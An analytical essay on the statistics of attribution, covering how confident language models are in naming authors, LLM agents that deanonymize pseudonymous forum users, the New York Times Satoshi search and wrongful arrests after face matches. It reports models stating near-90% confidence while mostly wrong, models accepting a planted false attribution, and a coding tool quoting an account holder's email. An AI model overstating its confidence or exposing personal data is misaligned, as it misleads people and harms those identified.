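On the scale, "likely" is always below Blackstone's threshold of 91%, and "very likely" covers values on both sides of it. An accusation that requires 91% confidence therefore needs "almost certain" or an actual number.

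In ICD 203, "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the topic, and is not a term on the likelihood scale. Analysts who have spent a year on a well-documented intrusion might have high confidence that there is a roughly even chance that a particular group was responsible. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If an agency announces only that it has "high confidence" that a state carried out an attack, readers need to ask for the likelihood term as well to have a probability they can compare with a threshold.

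US intelligence agencies agreed on high, moderate and low confidence levels but not on the criteria for each, according to a National Intelligence University (NIU) paper with information up to April 2019. All of them gave most weight to the quality of sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence levels without explaining them. Confidence is also not fully independent of likelihood. NIU's example of a nonsensical judgement is saying with low confidence that an invasion is almost certain.

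Security teams that share reports of cyberattacks have a similar problem. MISP, a platform for sharing these reports, has separate tags for likelihood and analytic confidence, but its guidance, *expressing confidence*, notes that reports often lack an overall confidence level.

### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

A person can ask a chatbot who wrote something and how sure it is. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested chatbots' stated confidence on a small task in July 2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered a question about happiness by hand, and six models had to match each answer to an age and gender. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

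| Model | Right | Mean stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The first two columns of figures come from the plain version of the task, while the correlations also include versions with extra instructions or context. For five of the six models, stated confidence did not usefully predict whether a guess was right, and three of them were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the five, although it looks well calibrated on average, at 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, but its correlation was weak.

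Lee's study shows that a model can be wrong most of the time while reporting confidence near 90%. But Lee used only three texts and chose them because the teenager's answer was unusually formal, so the study can't show how often models misjudge age in general.

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which models had to name the author of a text without web access or a list of candidates. The table covers about 3,100 recent public texts, including peer reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments. Its last column gives an upper limit calculated from their figures.

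| Model | Named the right person | Mean stated confidence | Right when at least 25% confident | Highest possible share right when at least 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 86.6% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% | 89% |
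| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 7.4% | 51% |

Gemini 4 Argon, for example, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 3.3% of its answers. It was correct in 14.8% of its answers, so even if it had been that confident in all of them, only 14.8 / (14.8 + 3.3), or 82%, of its confident answers would have been right, which is below Blackstone's threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 made such a mistake in only 0.3% of its answers, so its stated confidence is useful evidence, though it tends to be too low.

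The difference from Lee's results probably comes from both the task and the newer models. A model may recognise a person's writing if it has seen a lot of it, but guessing a stranger's age means relying on stereotypes about style. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 about the same Reddit comments five times. It was right all five times for 93% of the comments by users most familiar to it, and for 0.4% of those by users completely unfamiliar to it. So a calibration test that includes many prolific writers is a poor guide to how reliable a model's confidence is for someone who has published little.

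Asking a model the same question more than once is an easy extra check. Only a third of the comments received the same name in all five runs. In Qian's test, agreement across repeated runs was much better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error for vulnerabilities of 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. After Qian inserted one sentence blaming the wrong organisation, two models accepted the false attribution in 73% and 96% of cases, usually with high confidence.

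ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured the Brier scores of 15 leading models on a general benchmark. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Overall accuracy is therefore no substitute for testing a model's confidence.

Another approach is to ask for probabilities across several candidates. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which models divided probability among five possible authors of a paper. The researchers then added names to a suspect set until their combined probability reached a chosen confidence level. When the evidence cannot separate three candidates, reporting all three is more honest than naming one, but the set will still be wrong if the original list left out the real author.

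### What an adequate report contains

A person who has to judge or answer an accusation needs enough information to redo the calculation. This invented report on a flagged essay gives the minimum.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and date | Detector X, version 4.1, web interface, 3 November 2026 |
| Threshold | A flag is the label "AI"; "mixed" does not count |
| Test population | 1,200 take-home essays by this university's students, 2018–2021, and 400 AI answers to the same assignments |
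| False positive rate | 3 of 1,200, or 0.25% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.73%) |
| Recall | 380 of 400, or 95% (92% to 97%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 380, or 130 if the false positive rate is at the top of its interval |
| Assumed base rate | 10%, which gives a 98% probability that AI wrote the essay; a base rate of 2% gives 89% |
| Abstention rate | No result for 6% of essays, all under 250 words |
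| Known weak groups | Second-language writers: 2 false flags in 90 essays, or 2.2% (0.3% to 7.8%) |

The last row could change the outcome of a case. If the accused is a second-language writer and recall is the same for that group, the likelihood ratio falls from 380 to about 43. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that AI wrote the essay is then 83%, too low for a penalty that requires 91%.

For a language model, the first row should also state how the user accessed it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface. In an early run, Claude Code also quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. An investigator should therefore record the prompt and check what other information the model had access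 to.

The report should also define "AI-written". Desai and colleagues could not score Pangram on human texts edited by AI, because their benchmarks counted even very light edits as AI prose, while Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing reaches a certain amount.

Vendors supply only some of this information:

| Vendor | What the percentage means | Error information | What a university still has to find out |
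|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Share of qualifying text marked as likely AI | Claimed false positive rates of 1% for documents at launch and below 4% for single sentences | How likely the marking is to be right for its own students |
| GPTZero | Probability of each class: human, mixed or AI | Recall at a false positive rate of 1%, in a technical paper | How the probability changes with its own base rate |
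| Pangram | Share of text with AI patterns | No false flags on 9,687 English human texts, in Desai and colleagues' test of version 4.1 | Error rates for its own assignments and weakest groups |

The Pangram result puts the false positive rate below about 0.03%, by the rule of three, for texts like those tested. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the earlier independent tests also found very low rates. The university has to estimate the base rate itself and show the accused student how the result changes if that estimate is wrong.

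## Searching a large group for one anonymous writer

An investigator trying to identify an anonymous writer may have thousands of possible authors and no suspect. Searching them all takes a far more accurate method than checking one person, such as a student whose essay was flagged.

Suppose a tool compares an anonymous post with one person's known writing. It reports a match for 90% of true authors and 0.1% of other people, so a match makes the odds that a single suspect wrote the post 900 times higher. The table shows what happens if the investigator runs the tool on everyone in a pool.

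| People in the pool | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right if the author is in the pool | Share that are right if there is a 50% chance the author is in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 620 | 0.6 | 59% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

The number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the pool, but at most one match can be correct. For 91% of matches in a pool of 10,000 to be right, the tool could wrongly match no more than about nine people in a million, roughly a hundredth of its actual rate.

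Many systems avoid a long list of matches by ranking the candidates and naming the closest. Unless such a system can decline to name anyone, it will name someone even when the author is not in the pool. That person will look like a convincing suspect because the search picked them for their resemblance to the author. The closest of 620 strangers has a resemblance that only one stranger in 620 would have, and anyone who sees the evidence afterwards may mistake it for proof.

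### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model first removed names, handles and links from each user's history, and then the agent, which could search the web, tried to identify the user. It named the right person 226 times (67%) and the wrong person 25 times, and it abstained 86 times. (These figures add up to 337, not 338.) Of the names it gave, 90% were right, with a 95% interval of 86% to 93%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

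The results were less consistent in smaller groups. The agent correctly identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit and named the wrong person for five others. Among 36 people who had posted in a careers forum, it got nine right and one wrong. It also proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. Lermen and colleagues checked those names by hand and judged nine correct, so that result is less certain than the others.

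For a larger test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. One model summarised what each person's posts revealed, software found the most similar summaries, and stronger models compared the closest candidates and gave a confidence level. If the confidence was below a cut-off, the system did not name a match. With the cut-off set for 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, meaning the system matched about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly. That is about one false match for every 20 million possible pairs of profile and account, which is the sort of error rate a search this large requires. The 45.1% is not very stable, since recall was only 33.0% in the paper's experiment on pool sizes, at the same precision and number of candidates.

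As the pool grows, a system that can decline to answer can keep its precision by naming fewer people. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, at least a year apart, and matched the halves. Recall at 90% precision was 67.3% with 10,000 candidates. Extending the trend from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gives a recall of about 35% with a million candidates, but Lermen and colleagues warn that this estimate has large margins of error.

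People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated recall for people who are trying to hide, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real searches. Even if it does, precision, the share of the agent's names that are right, will fall if the agent identifies fewer people. The agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the Hacker News users. If it did the same for careful users but correctly identified only 10% of them, just 57% of its names would be right.

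People who have written more are also easier to identify. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, with 90% of the proposed matches correct, they found 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

### When the writer may not be in the pool

All the recall figures from these matching tests assume that the right person is among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues also give a formula for precision when that is uncertain. Write π for the probability that the writer has a match in the pool, and R for recall. There are two kinds of mistake. M is the share of writers in the pool for whom the system names somebody else, and F is the share of writers outside the pool for whom it names anyone at all:

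precision = π × R / (π × R + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

Suppose a system correctly names 45% of the writers who are in the pool (its recall), names the wrong person for 0.5% of them (M), and names someone for 1% of the writers who are not in the pool (F). If every writer is in the pool, 99% of the names it gives are correct (its precision). Precision falls to 97% if half of the writers are in the pool, and to 31% if one in 100 is.

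They report that their method keeps a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 has a match. In a million queries, that would mean nine correct names and only one wrong one, so F, the rate at which the system names someone when there is no match, would have to be about one in a million. But the test had only 5,000 queries without a match. Even if the system gave no name for any of them, by the rule of three F could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would reduce precision to 1.5%.

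The formula also explains why recall levels off at 9%. A single wrong name among the 5,000 would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so the 90% figure must come from a cut-off that produced no wrong names. When F is zero, π cancels out of the formula, so the estimate would be the same if one query in a billion had a match. The paper's appendix derives the formula and repeats the analysis at 99% precision, but its text gives no interval for F.

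The data support 90% precision at 9% recall if at least about 6% of queries have a match. If only one in 10,000 had a match, supporting that claim would take around three million unmatched queries in which the method never named anyone. Lermen and colleagues' broader conclusion is that the method would still find the few identifiable people. They call this a conjecture, and it may be true.

An investigator rarely knows π. If only employees could have leaked the information, π is close to 1 for a full staff list. It may be much lower when the investigator searches LinkedIn profiles for the owner of an anonymous forum account, since many people have no profile. A report that names someone should therefore state the π it assumes.

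### The New York Times's search for Bitcoin's creator

Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of whoever published the design of Bitcoin in October 2008 and stopped working on it publicly in April 2011. In April 2026, the *New York Times* investigation *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) argued that Satoshi is Adam Back, a British cryptographer. Back invented Hashcash, a puzzle system that Bitcoin adapted, but denies being Satoshi.

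Carreyrou suspected Back before the main search began. He had found Back's manner in a documentary suspicious, and then listed more than 100 distinctive words and phrases from Satoshi's writing. Of the dozen or so usual suspects, only Back had used nearly all of them in his posts on X.

The reporters then collected the archives of three mailing lists used by cryptographers, from 1992 to the day before Satoshi appeared. More than 34,000 people had posted to them. Removing everyone with fewer than ten posts left 1,615 people, and removing those who had never discussed digital money left 620, who had written 134,308 posts. Satoshi could be in this pool only after posting at least ten times under another name. Carreyrou had reasons to think this had happened, since Satoshi announced Bitcoin on one of the lists and seemed to know some of its members. But if Satoshi had only read the lists, the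 pool would not include Satoshi, and somebody else would still rank first.

The first analysis counted words in Satoshi's writing that have no synonyms, most of them technical terms. Back shared 521 of these words, more than anyone else. The count partly reflects subject matter. Bitcoin uses Back's invention, so his posts would share vocabulary with Satoshi's writing no matter who designed Bitcoin.

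The second analysis used an AI model to find 325 hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing. Back had made 67 of the same errors, and the next closest person had made 38. This is the better evidence of the two because the list of errors came from Satoshi's text alone. But Carreyrou decided to look at hyphens after noticing that Back and Satoshi misused them in similar ways.

The third step removed everyone who lacked any of Satoshi's writing habits. Who Wrote Bitcoin's *The NYT Investigation* (2026), a critique on an anonymous website, lists how many people were left after each step.

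| Habit | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| None applied yet | 620 |
| Sometimes puts two spaces between sentences | 562 |
| Uses British spellings | 434 |
| Sometimes confuses "its" and "it's" | 114 |
| Ends some sentences with "also" | 56 |
| Writes "bugfix", "half way" and "down side" | 20 |
| Hyphenates "double-spending" but not "file sharing" or "noun based" | 8 |
| Alternates between "e-mail" and "email", "cheque" and "check", and similar pairs | 1 (Back) |

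Some of these habits are weak evidence of authorship. In the mailing-list thread *MAybe he's Adam Back, maybe not*, Bellovin (2026) quotes Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist who says that linguistic analysis has wrongly identified him as Satoshi a couple of times. One clue was double spacing, which Gutmann says people were taught when they learned to touch-type before the mid-1990s. In the table, 562 of the 620 candidates sometimes used two spaces, so the habit can multiply the odds for any of them by at most 1.1.

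### Why the search was likely to end with Back

The third analysis used habits that Carreyrou had noticed while reading more than a thousand of Back's posts alongside Satoshi's. Back was therefore bound to pass, and the analysis could only show how many others passed too. Who Wrote Bitcoin calls this circular.

The New York Times' *4 takeaways from our search for Bitcoin's creator* (2026) lists 14 habits of Satoshi's. Suppose every candidate has an independent 50% chance of sharing each of Satoshi's habits. An investigator picks any innocent candidate, finds 14 habits that person happens to share with Satoshi, and removes everyone who lacks even one. Each of the other 619 candidates has a 1 in 16,384 chance of remaining, so there is a 96% chance that only the chosen person is left. Real habits are not shared at random like this, and some are much rarer than others, but a list made this way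 can easily single out the wrong person.

The same problem affects the rarer clues. Eight people on two of the lists had hyphenated "proof-of-work" as a noun, four had mentioned an online currency called WebMoney, and only Back had done both. If the two groups were random picks from 620 people, they would share 0.05 people on average. But 100 phrases can be paired in almost 5,000 ways, and if every pair were this rare, about 250 overlaps would still occur by chance.

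Back also objects that he has left so much archived writing that he is more likely to match Satoshi, whoever Satoshi is (Quartz, 2026). Most of the conditions require only that a person sometimes does something, and people who write more have more chances to do it. The 620 candidates averaged 217 posts each. A habit that appears in one post out of 500 will show up at least once for 35% of people with 217 posts and 86% of people with 1,000. With seven such habits, someone with 1,000 posts has a 36% chance of showing them all, about 500 times the chance of someone with 217.

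This weakens the evidence against Back but can't explain all of it. According to Carreyrou and Freedman, the people who came closest to Back on shared words had written many more posts than he had. They had more chances to show every habit, yet the third analysis eliminated them.

The test would have been better if the reporters had chosen the habits from Satoshi's writing before reading any suspect's. They could also have run the whole procedure on other list members with their names hidden, first with the true writer in the pool and then without. That would have shown how often the method identifies the right person, and how often it produces a match when the right person is missing.

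### The linguist's inconclusive result

The *Times* says that all three of its writing analyses pointed to Back. It had also commissioned a fourth from Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist who had helped it identify the people behind the QAnon conspiracy movement. Cafiero's form of stylometry measures how often a writer uses common words such as "the" and "of", because people rarely choose these deliberately.

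Cafiero compared the paper that introduced Bitcoin with academic writing by 12 suspects. Back was the closest match, but Hal Finney, another early cryptographer, was almost indistinguishable from him. When Cafiero measured the distance between texts another way, other suspects were closer than Back. He called both results inconclusive.

Carreyrou explains the result by suggesting that Satoshi may have disguised his style. This is plausible, since Back proposed software in 1998 to help writers do so. But disguise would make the result uninformative, so it wouldn't support the case against Back. It would also cast doubt on the other analyses, since someone who deliberately changed his common words could have changed his spelling and hyphenation too.

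A search like this may also have little usable text for a candidate. Cafiero could use only two documents by Back, a thesis and the Hashcash paper, because Back had co-written most of his papers. Subject matter can also affect the result. ULC Legal's *A Blind Stylometric Search Across 12,979 Authors and 104,901 Texts* describes a law firm's search in which the top match of an earlier study lost first place after the firm changed its method and added mailing-list authors to the pool. The firm attributes the earlier result to shared subject matter, since that person writes extensively about Bitcoin's design.

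### The estimate above 99.99%

Eric Ringger then combined the evidence in a Bayesian model. *The Bayesian Model*, from Who Wrote Bitcoin, reproduces that model and gives a likelihood ratio for each of ten clues.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| British academic, active in cryptography in the 1990s | 90 |
| Posts outlining a similar system in the 1990s | 7 |
| Bitcoin paper cites Hashcash and b-money, an earlier digital cash proposal | 20 |
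| Rhetorical patterns | 13 |
| Citation of b-money | 4 |
| Academic style of the Bitcoin paper | 30 |
| Vocabulary and phrasing | 6 |
| Evasive behaviour in an interview | 4 |
| Public denial of earlier contact with Satoshi | 0.5 |
| Inconsistency in email metadata | 0.7 |

The product is about 165 million. If the starting chance that Back is Satoshi is one in 10,000, the product raises it to 99.994%, and if the starting chance is one in 620, the product raises it to 99.9996%.

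The model accounts for some connections between clues. Ringger set the ratio for Back's 1990s posts assuming his background was already known, and the ratios for rhetoric, vocabulary and the b-money citation assuming the posts were known too. But the model then multiplies those last three as if they were independent, although rhetoric and vocabulary describe the same writing. It also counts the b-money citation twice and treats the academic style of the Bitcoin paper as separate from the fact that Back is an academic. The starting figure of one in 620 already reflects the *Times*'s decision to limit the pool to people who discussed digital money on cryptography lists, and the ratio of 90 counts that in Back's favor again.

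If the three writing clues count as one, with the largest of their ratios, 30, and the two citation clues count as one, with a ratio of 20, the product falls to about 529,000. With a starting probability of one in 10,000, that gives a probability of 98%. Leaving out the writing clues lowers it to 64%. Who Wrote Bitcoin adds three clues from the two men's computer code, which mostly looks different, and gives them a combined ratio of 0.6. Including them lowers the 64% to 51%.

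None of these figures is a good estimate, because every ratio is somebody's judgement. The website tests the model by changing each ratio at random, usually by up to a factor of two, and the probability stays very high. However, each run still multiplies the same overlapping clues, so the test cannot detect double counting. It also cannot correct for how the clues were chosen. They came from an investigation that was building a case against one man, and a similarity found by searching a thousand posts should get a much lower ratio than one predicted in advance.

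The published 99.99% is not a sound basis for naming anyone. Depending on how the calculation handles overlapping clues, this evidence may not meet even an illustrative 99% threshold for public naming.

### What has happened since

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?*, took no side and wrote that the *Times* article "is convincing, but it's written to be convincing". Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, thought confirmation bias had probably led the *Times* to the wrong answer. Gutmann (2026) argued in a later message that analysts should compare code, since several list members had published plenty of it. Code is also limited as evidence, because programmers can change their habits between projects.

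As of 3 December 2026, nobody had proved who Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi, is, according to 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It also reports that studies of Satoshi's writing style have reached very different answers. One ranked Craig Wright highly, although the High Court in London found in 2024 that Wright was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale.

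Being named as Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, is dangerous whether or not the identification is correct. Satoshi may control about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth roughly $139 billion at their 2025 peak. Ray Dillinger, who exchanged emails with Satoshi, warned in a comment on Schneier's post that armed robbers could break into the home of anyone identified as Satoshi and demand keys the person does not have.

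Satoshi could settle the question by signing a new message with one of the private keys from Bitcoin's early days. An innocent suspect has no equivalent way to prove that he is not Satoshi. Even a signature may not remain good evidence for long, because anyone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys of many early coins and sign as Satoshi.

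## Checking an identification against independent evidence

Unlike Adam Back, people accused of defrauding a bank or approaching a child in a restaurant can often show they are innocent, because the culprit had to be in a particular place at a particular time. Investigators can check bank and phone records, compare fingerprints or ask for an alibi. Similarly, a university can look at a student's drafts or hold an oral examination.

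A check corroborates a match only if it could have come out differently and does not rely on the feature used to find the match. For example, a face search might pick a man out of millions because he looks like the person in a security video. If a detective then compares the two pictures and agrees that they look alike, the detective has learned almost nothing, because the pictures were almost bound to look similar. The search would have returned a lookalike even if the culprit's photograph were not in the database.

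Likelihood ratios put a size on this, with one adjustment. When a check follows a match, its ratio has to compare a guilty suspect with an innocent person whom the system would also match:

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the match × ratio of the check among people who match

The table assumes a 10% probability of guilt before each check and a suspect who lives in another state. A face search produced the suspect in every row except the third. The percentages are illustrative.

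| Result of the check | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective thinks the two photographs look alike | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| A witness picks the suspect from a lineup | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A witness picks a suspect whom police found through a number plate | 60% | 6% | 10 | 53% |
| Phone records put the suspect's phone near the crime | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 99% |
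| Bank records show the suspect shopping 1,200 miles away at the time | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The detective's comparison and the lineup together raise the probability to only about 17%, and even that assumes they are independent, which they are not. Starting from 10%, it takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 50%, and 171 to reach the 95% used earlier as an illustrative threshold for arrest. One phone record can raise the probability that far, but further comparisons of the same two faces never will.

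The phone record is useful partly because it can also help the suspect. If the phone was somewhere else, the probability of guilt falls to about 2%, but not to zero, because a guilty person might have left it at home or lent it to somebody.

### How a face search taints a lineup

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at the suspect's photograph among several "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. If police found the suspect through a number plate, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a mistaken witness is as likely to choose any one filler as the suspect. A face search removes that protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit.

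The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, explains in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, why the fillers in a lineup make a mistaken identification more likely after a facial recognition search. The search finds a suspect who resembles the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, since they don't have the culprit to match, so the fillers resemble the culprit less closely than the suspect does. An innocent lookalike is then the best likeness in the lineup, and a witness with a good memory may be the most likely to choose that person.

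The complaint's conclusion that the witness "merely repeats" the match is slightly too strong. A witness may remember something the camera missed, such as height, voice or a tattoo, and reject a lookalike because of it, which is why the table gives the lineup a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1. Police could also raise the ratio by choosing fillers from the search's other close matches who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were in prison that day. An innocent suspect would then be one of several people who look like the culprit.

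Dillon's case began shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, when police in Jacksonville Beach answered a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face-search program, which listed Dillon as a possible match. He was a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. A restaurant worker picked him out of a lineup, and police arrested him in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he sued in June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The details of the investigation come from his lawsuit and give only his side.

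The search reportedly produced what Tampa Bay 28 calls a "93% match", from images that police had taken off a computer screen. The 93% measures how close two mathematical descriptions of faces are. As of 2022, the statewide system, known as FACES, held more than 38.5 million images. Suppose only one in a million images of people other than the culprit would score as high as Dillon's. About 38 images of innocent people would still reach that score. Even if the culprit's image were also among the high-scoring ones, the chance that any given one showed him would be under 3% if nothing else distinguished them.

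According to the complaint, as CBS News reports it, the worker who picked Dillon had not seen the man approach the girl, and police never showed any photographs to the girl, who had seen him. The worker also said that the man was a regular customer, which was more useful evidence than his face. It is hard to see how Dillon, who lived five hours away, could have been one. Suppose the chance that the culprit was a regular is 20% if he was somebody else, and 0.1% if he was Dillon. The worker's statement is then 200 times less likely if the culprit was Dillon. Even an officer who had wrongly treated the lineup as independent evidence, and so thought Dillon 53% likely to be guilty, should have lowered that estimate to about 0.6%.

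The complaint alleges that the officer left this out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and a search of number-plate cameras that found no sign of his vehicles in the county around that date. The camera search is the weaker evidence of innocence, because a guilty man could have travelled in another car or missed the cameras. But each of these could instead have pointed to Dillon's guilt, and none depended on what he looked like.

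### Angela Lipps and the unasked question

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran a photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face-search service with more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media. The search matched it to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, and West Fargo police passed her name to Fargo. A Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded from her features, build and hair that she was the thief, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*.

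US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. Nobody from the Fargo police had spoken to her. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Her lawyer, Jay Greenwood, asked for her bank records, and Fargo police met him and Lipps on 19 December. The records showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at times when police believed she was in Fargo. Prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest, by which time she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

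The match does not explain all 163 days Lipps was held. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) cites her own complaint, which states that Tennessee held her while resolving alleged probation violations from unrelated matters. FindLaw attributes the long detention to her attempt to contest extradition. Neither delay would have occurred in the same way without the Fargo warrant.

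Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation by saying that his officers had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". A person carried out those steps, but they still depended on the software's match, because the detective was judging whether a woman looked like the suspect after the software had selected her for that resemblance.

In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged that his detectives had made a more basic mistake by assuming that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photographs as well as the fake card, as MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports. Early coverage made the same assumption. A thief can put anyone's picture on a fake card, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on it. According to Lipps's complaint, she also differed from the woman in the surveillance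 video in build, facial features and tattoos.

Police would have prevented the arrest by finding out where Lipps was on the days of the withdrawals. Once they saw that information, the case ended five days later. Police can get bank records or phone location data through the courts without telling the account holder, which avoids the risk that a phone call would warn a guilty suspect. They also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA, according to Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer quoted in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026).

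Fargo police could also have corrected the error much sooner. Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that a local station obtained an email showing that six Fargo detectives learned of the arrest in July, nearly five months before the police say they knew. If one of them had interviewed Lipps that week, she might not have lost her home.

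Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all of her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2 December 2026). Fargo's interim chief told A&E that prosecutors could refile the charges if further investigation supported them, so the police have not formally cleared her.

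### One match, three counties and an unknown total

Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe a case in which a single search result came to seem stronger as it passed between agencies. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

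The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. All three forces had only the same anonymous search and their own view that the two women looked alike. But a detective in the third county could easily have believed that the other two forces had their own grounds for suspecting Williams, who spent six months in jail.

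Williams's social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler list similar evidence in other wrongful arrests:

| Person | Arrest | Evidence that pointed away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | Full tattoo sleeves, which the suspect lacked |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | Eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
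| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

Yu and Wessler counted 14 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false face match. By the time of Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU had added a man from North Carolina, bringing its count to 15. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search in Dillon's case, held the North Carolina man for nearly three months. Most of the people on the list are Black.

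Nobody can turn that count into an error rate, because there is no national figure for arrests that followed a face search. If there were 1,000 such arrests, 15 wrongful ones would be 1.5% of them, but if there were 100,000, they would be 0.015%. The count of 15 is also too low. Wessler says that police often don't tell defence lawyers, or even judges, that they used the technology, and people who never learn of a search cannot report that it was wrong. Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

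In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness wrongly picked the lookalike from a lineup, so a lineup is not a dependable safeguard against a false match. This share doesn't measure how often lineups after a face search go wrong, because when a witness rejected an innocent lookalike, police probably made no arrest and the case never reached the list.

### The 94% gait match

On the evening of 5 January 2021, someone in a mask and a grey hoodie left pipe bombs outside the headquarters of the Republican and Democratic parties in Washington. Neither bomb exploded. On 8 November 2025, the conservative outlet Blaze News named Shauni Kerkhoff, a former Capitol Police officer, as a "forensic match" for the bomber. Its evidence was gait analysis, which compares how people walk. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* reports that the story put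 the match at 94% to 98% and relied on an analyst it did not name and surveillance footage it did not publish.

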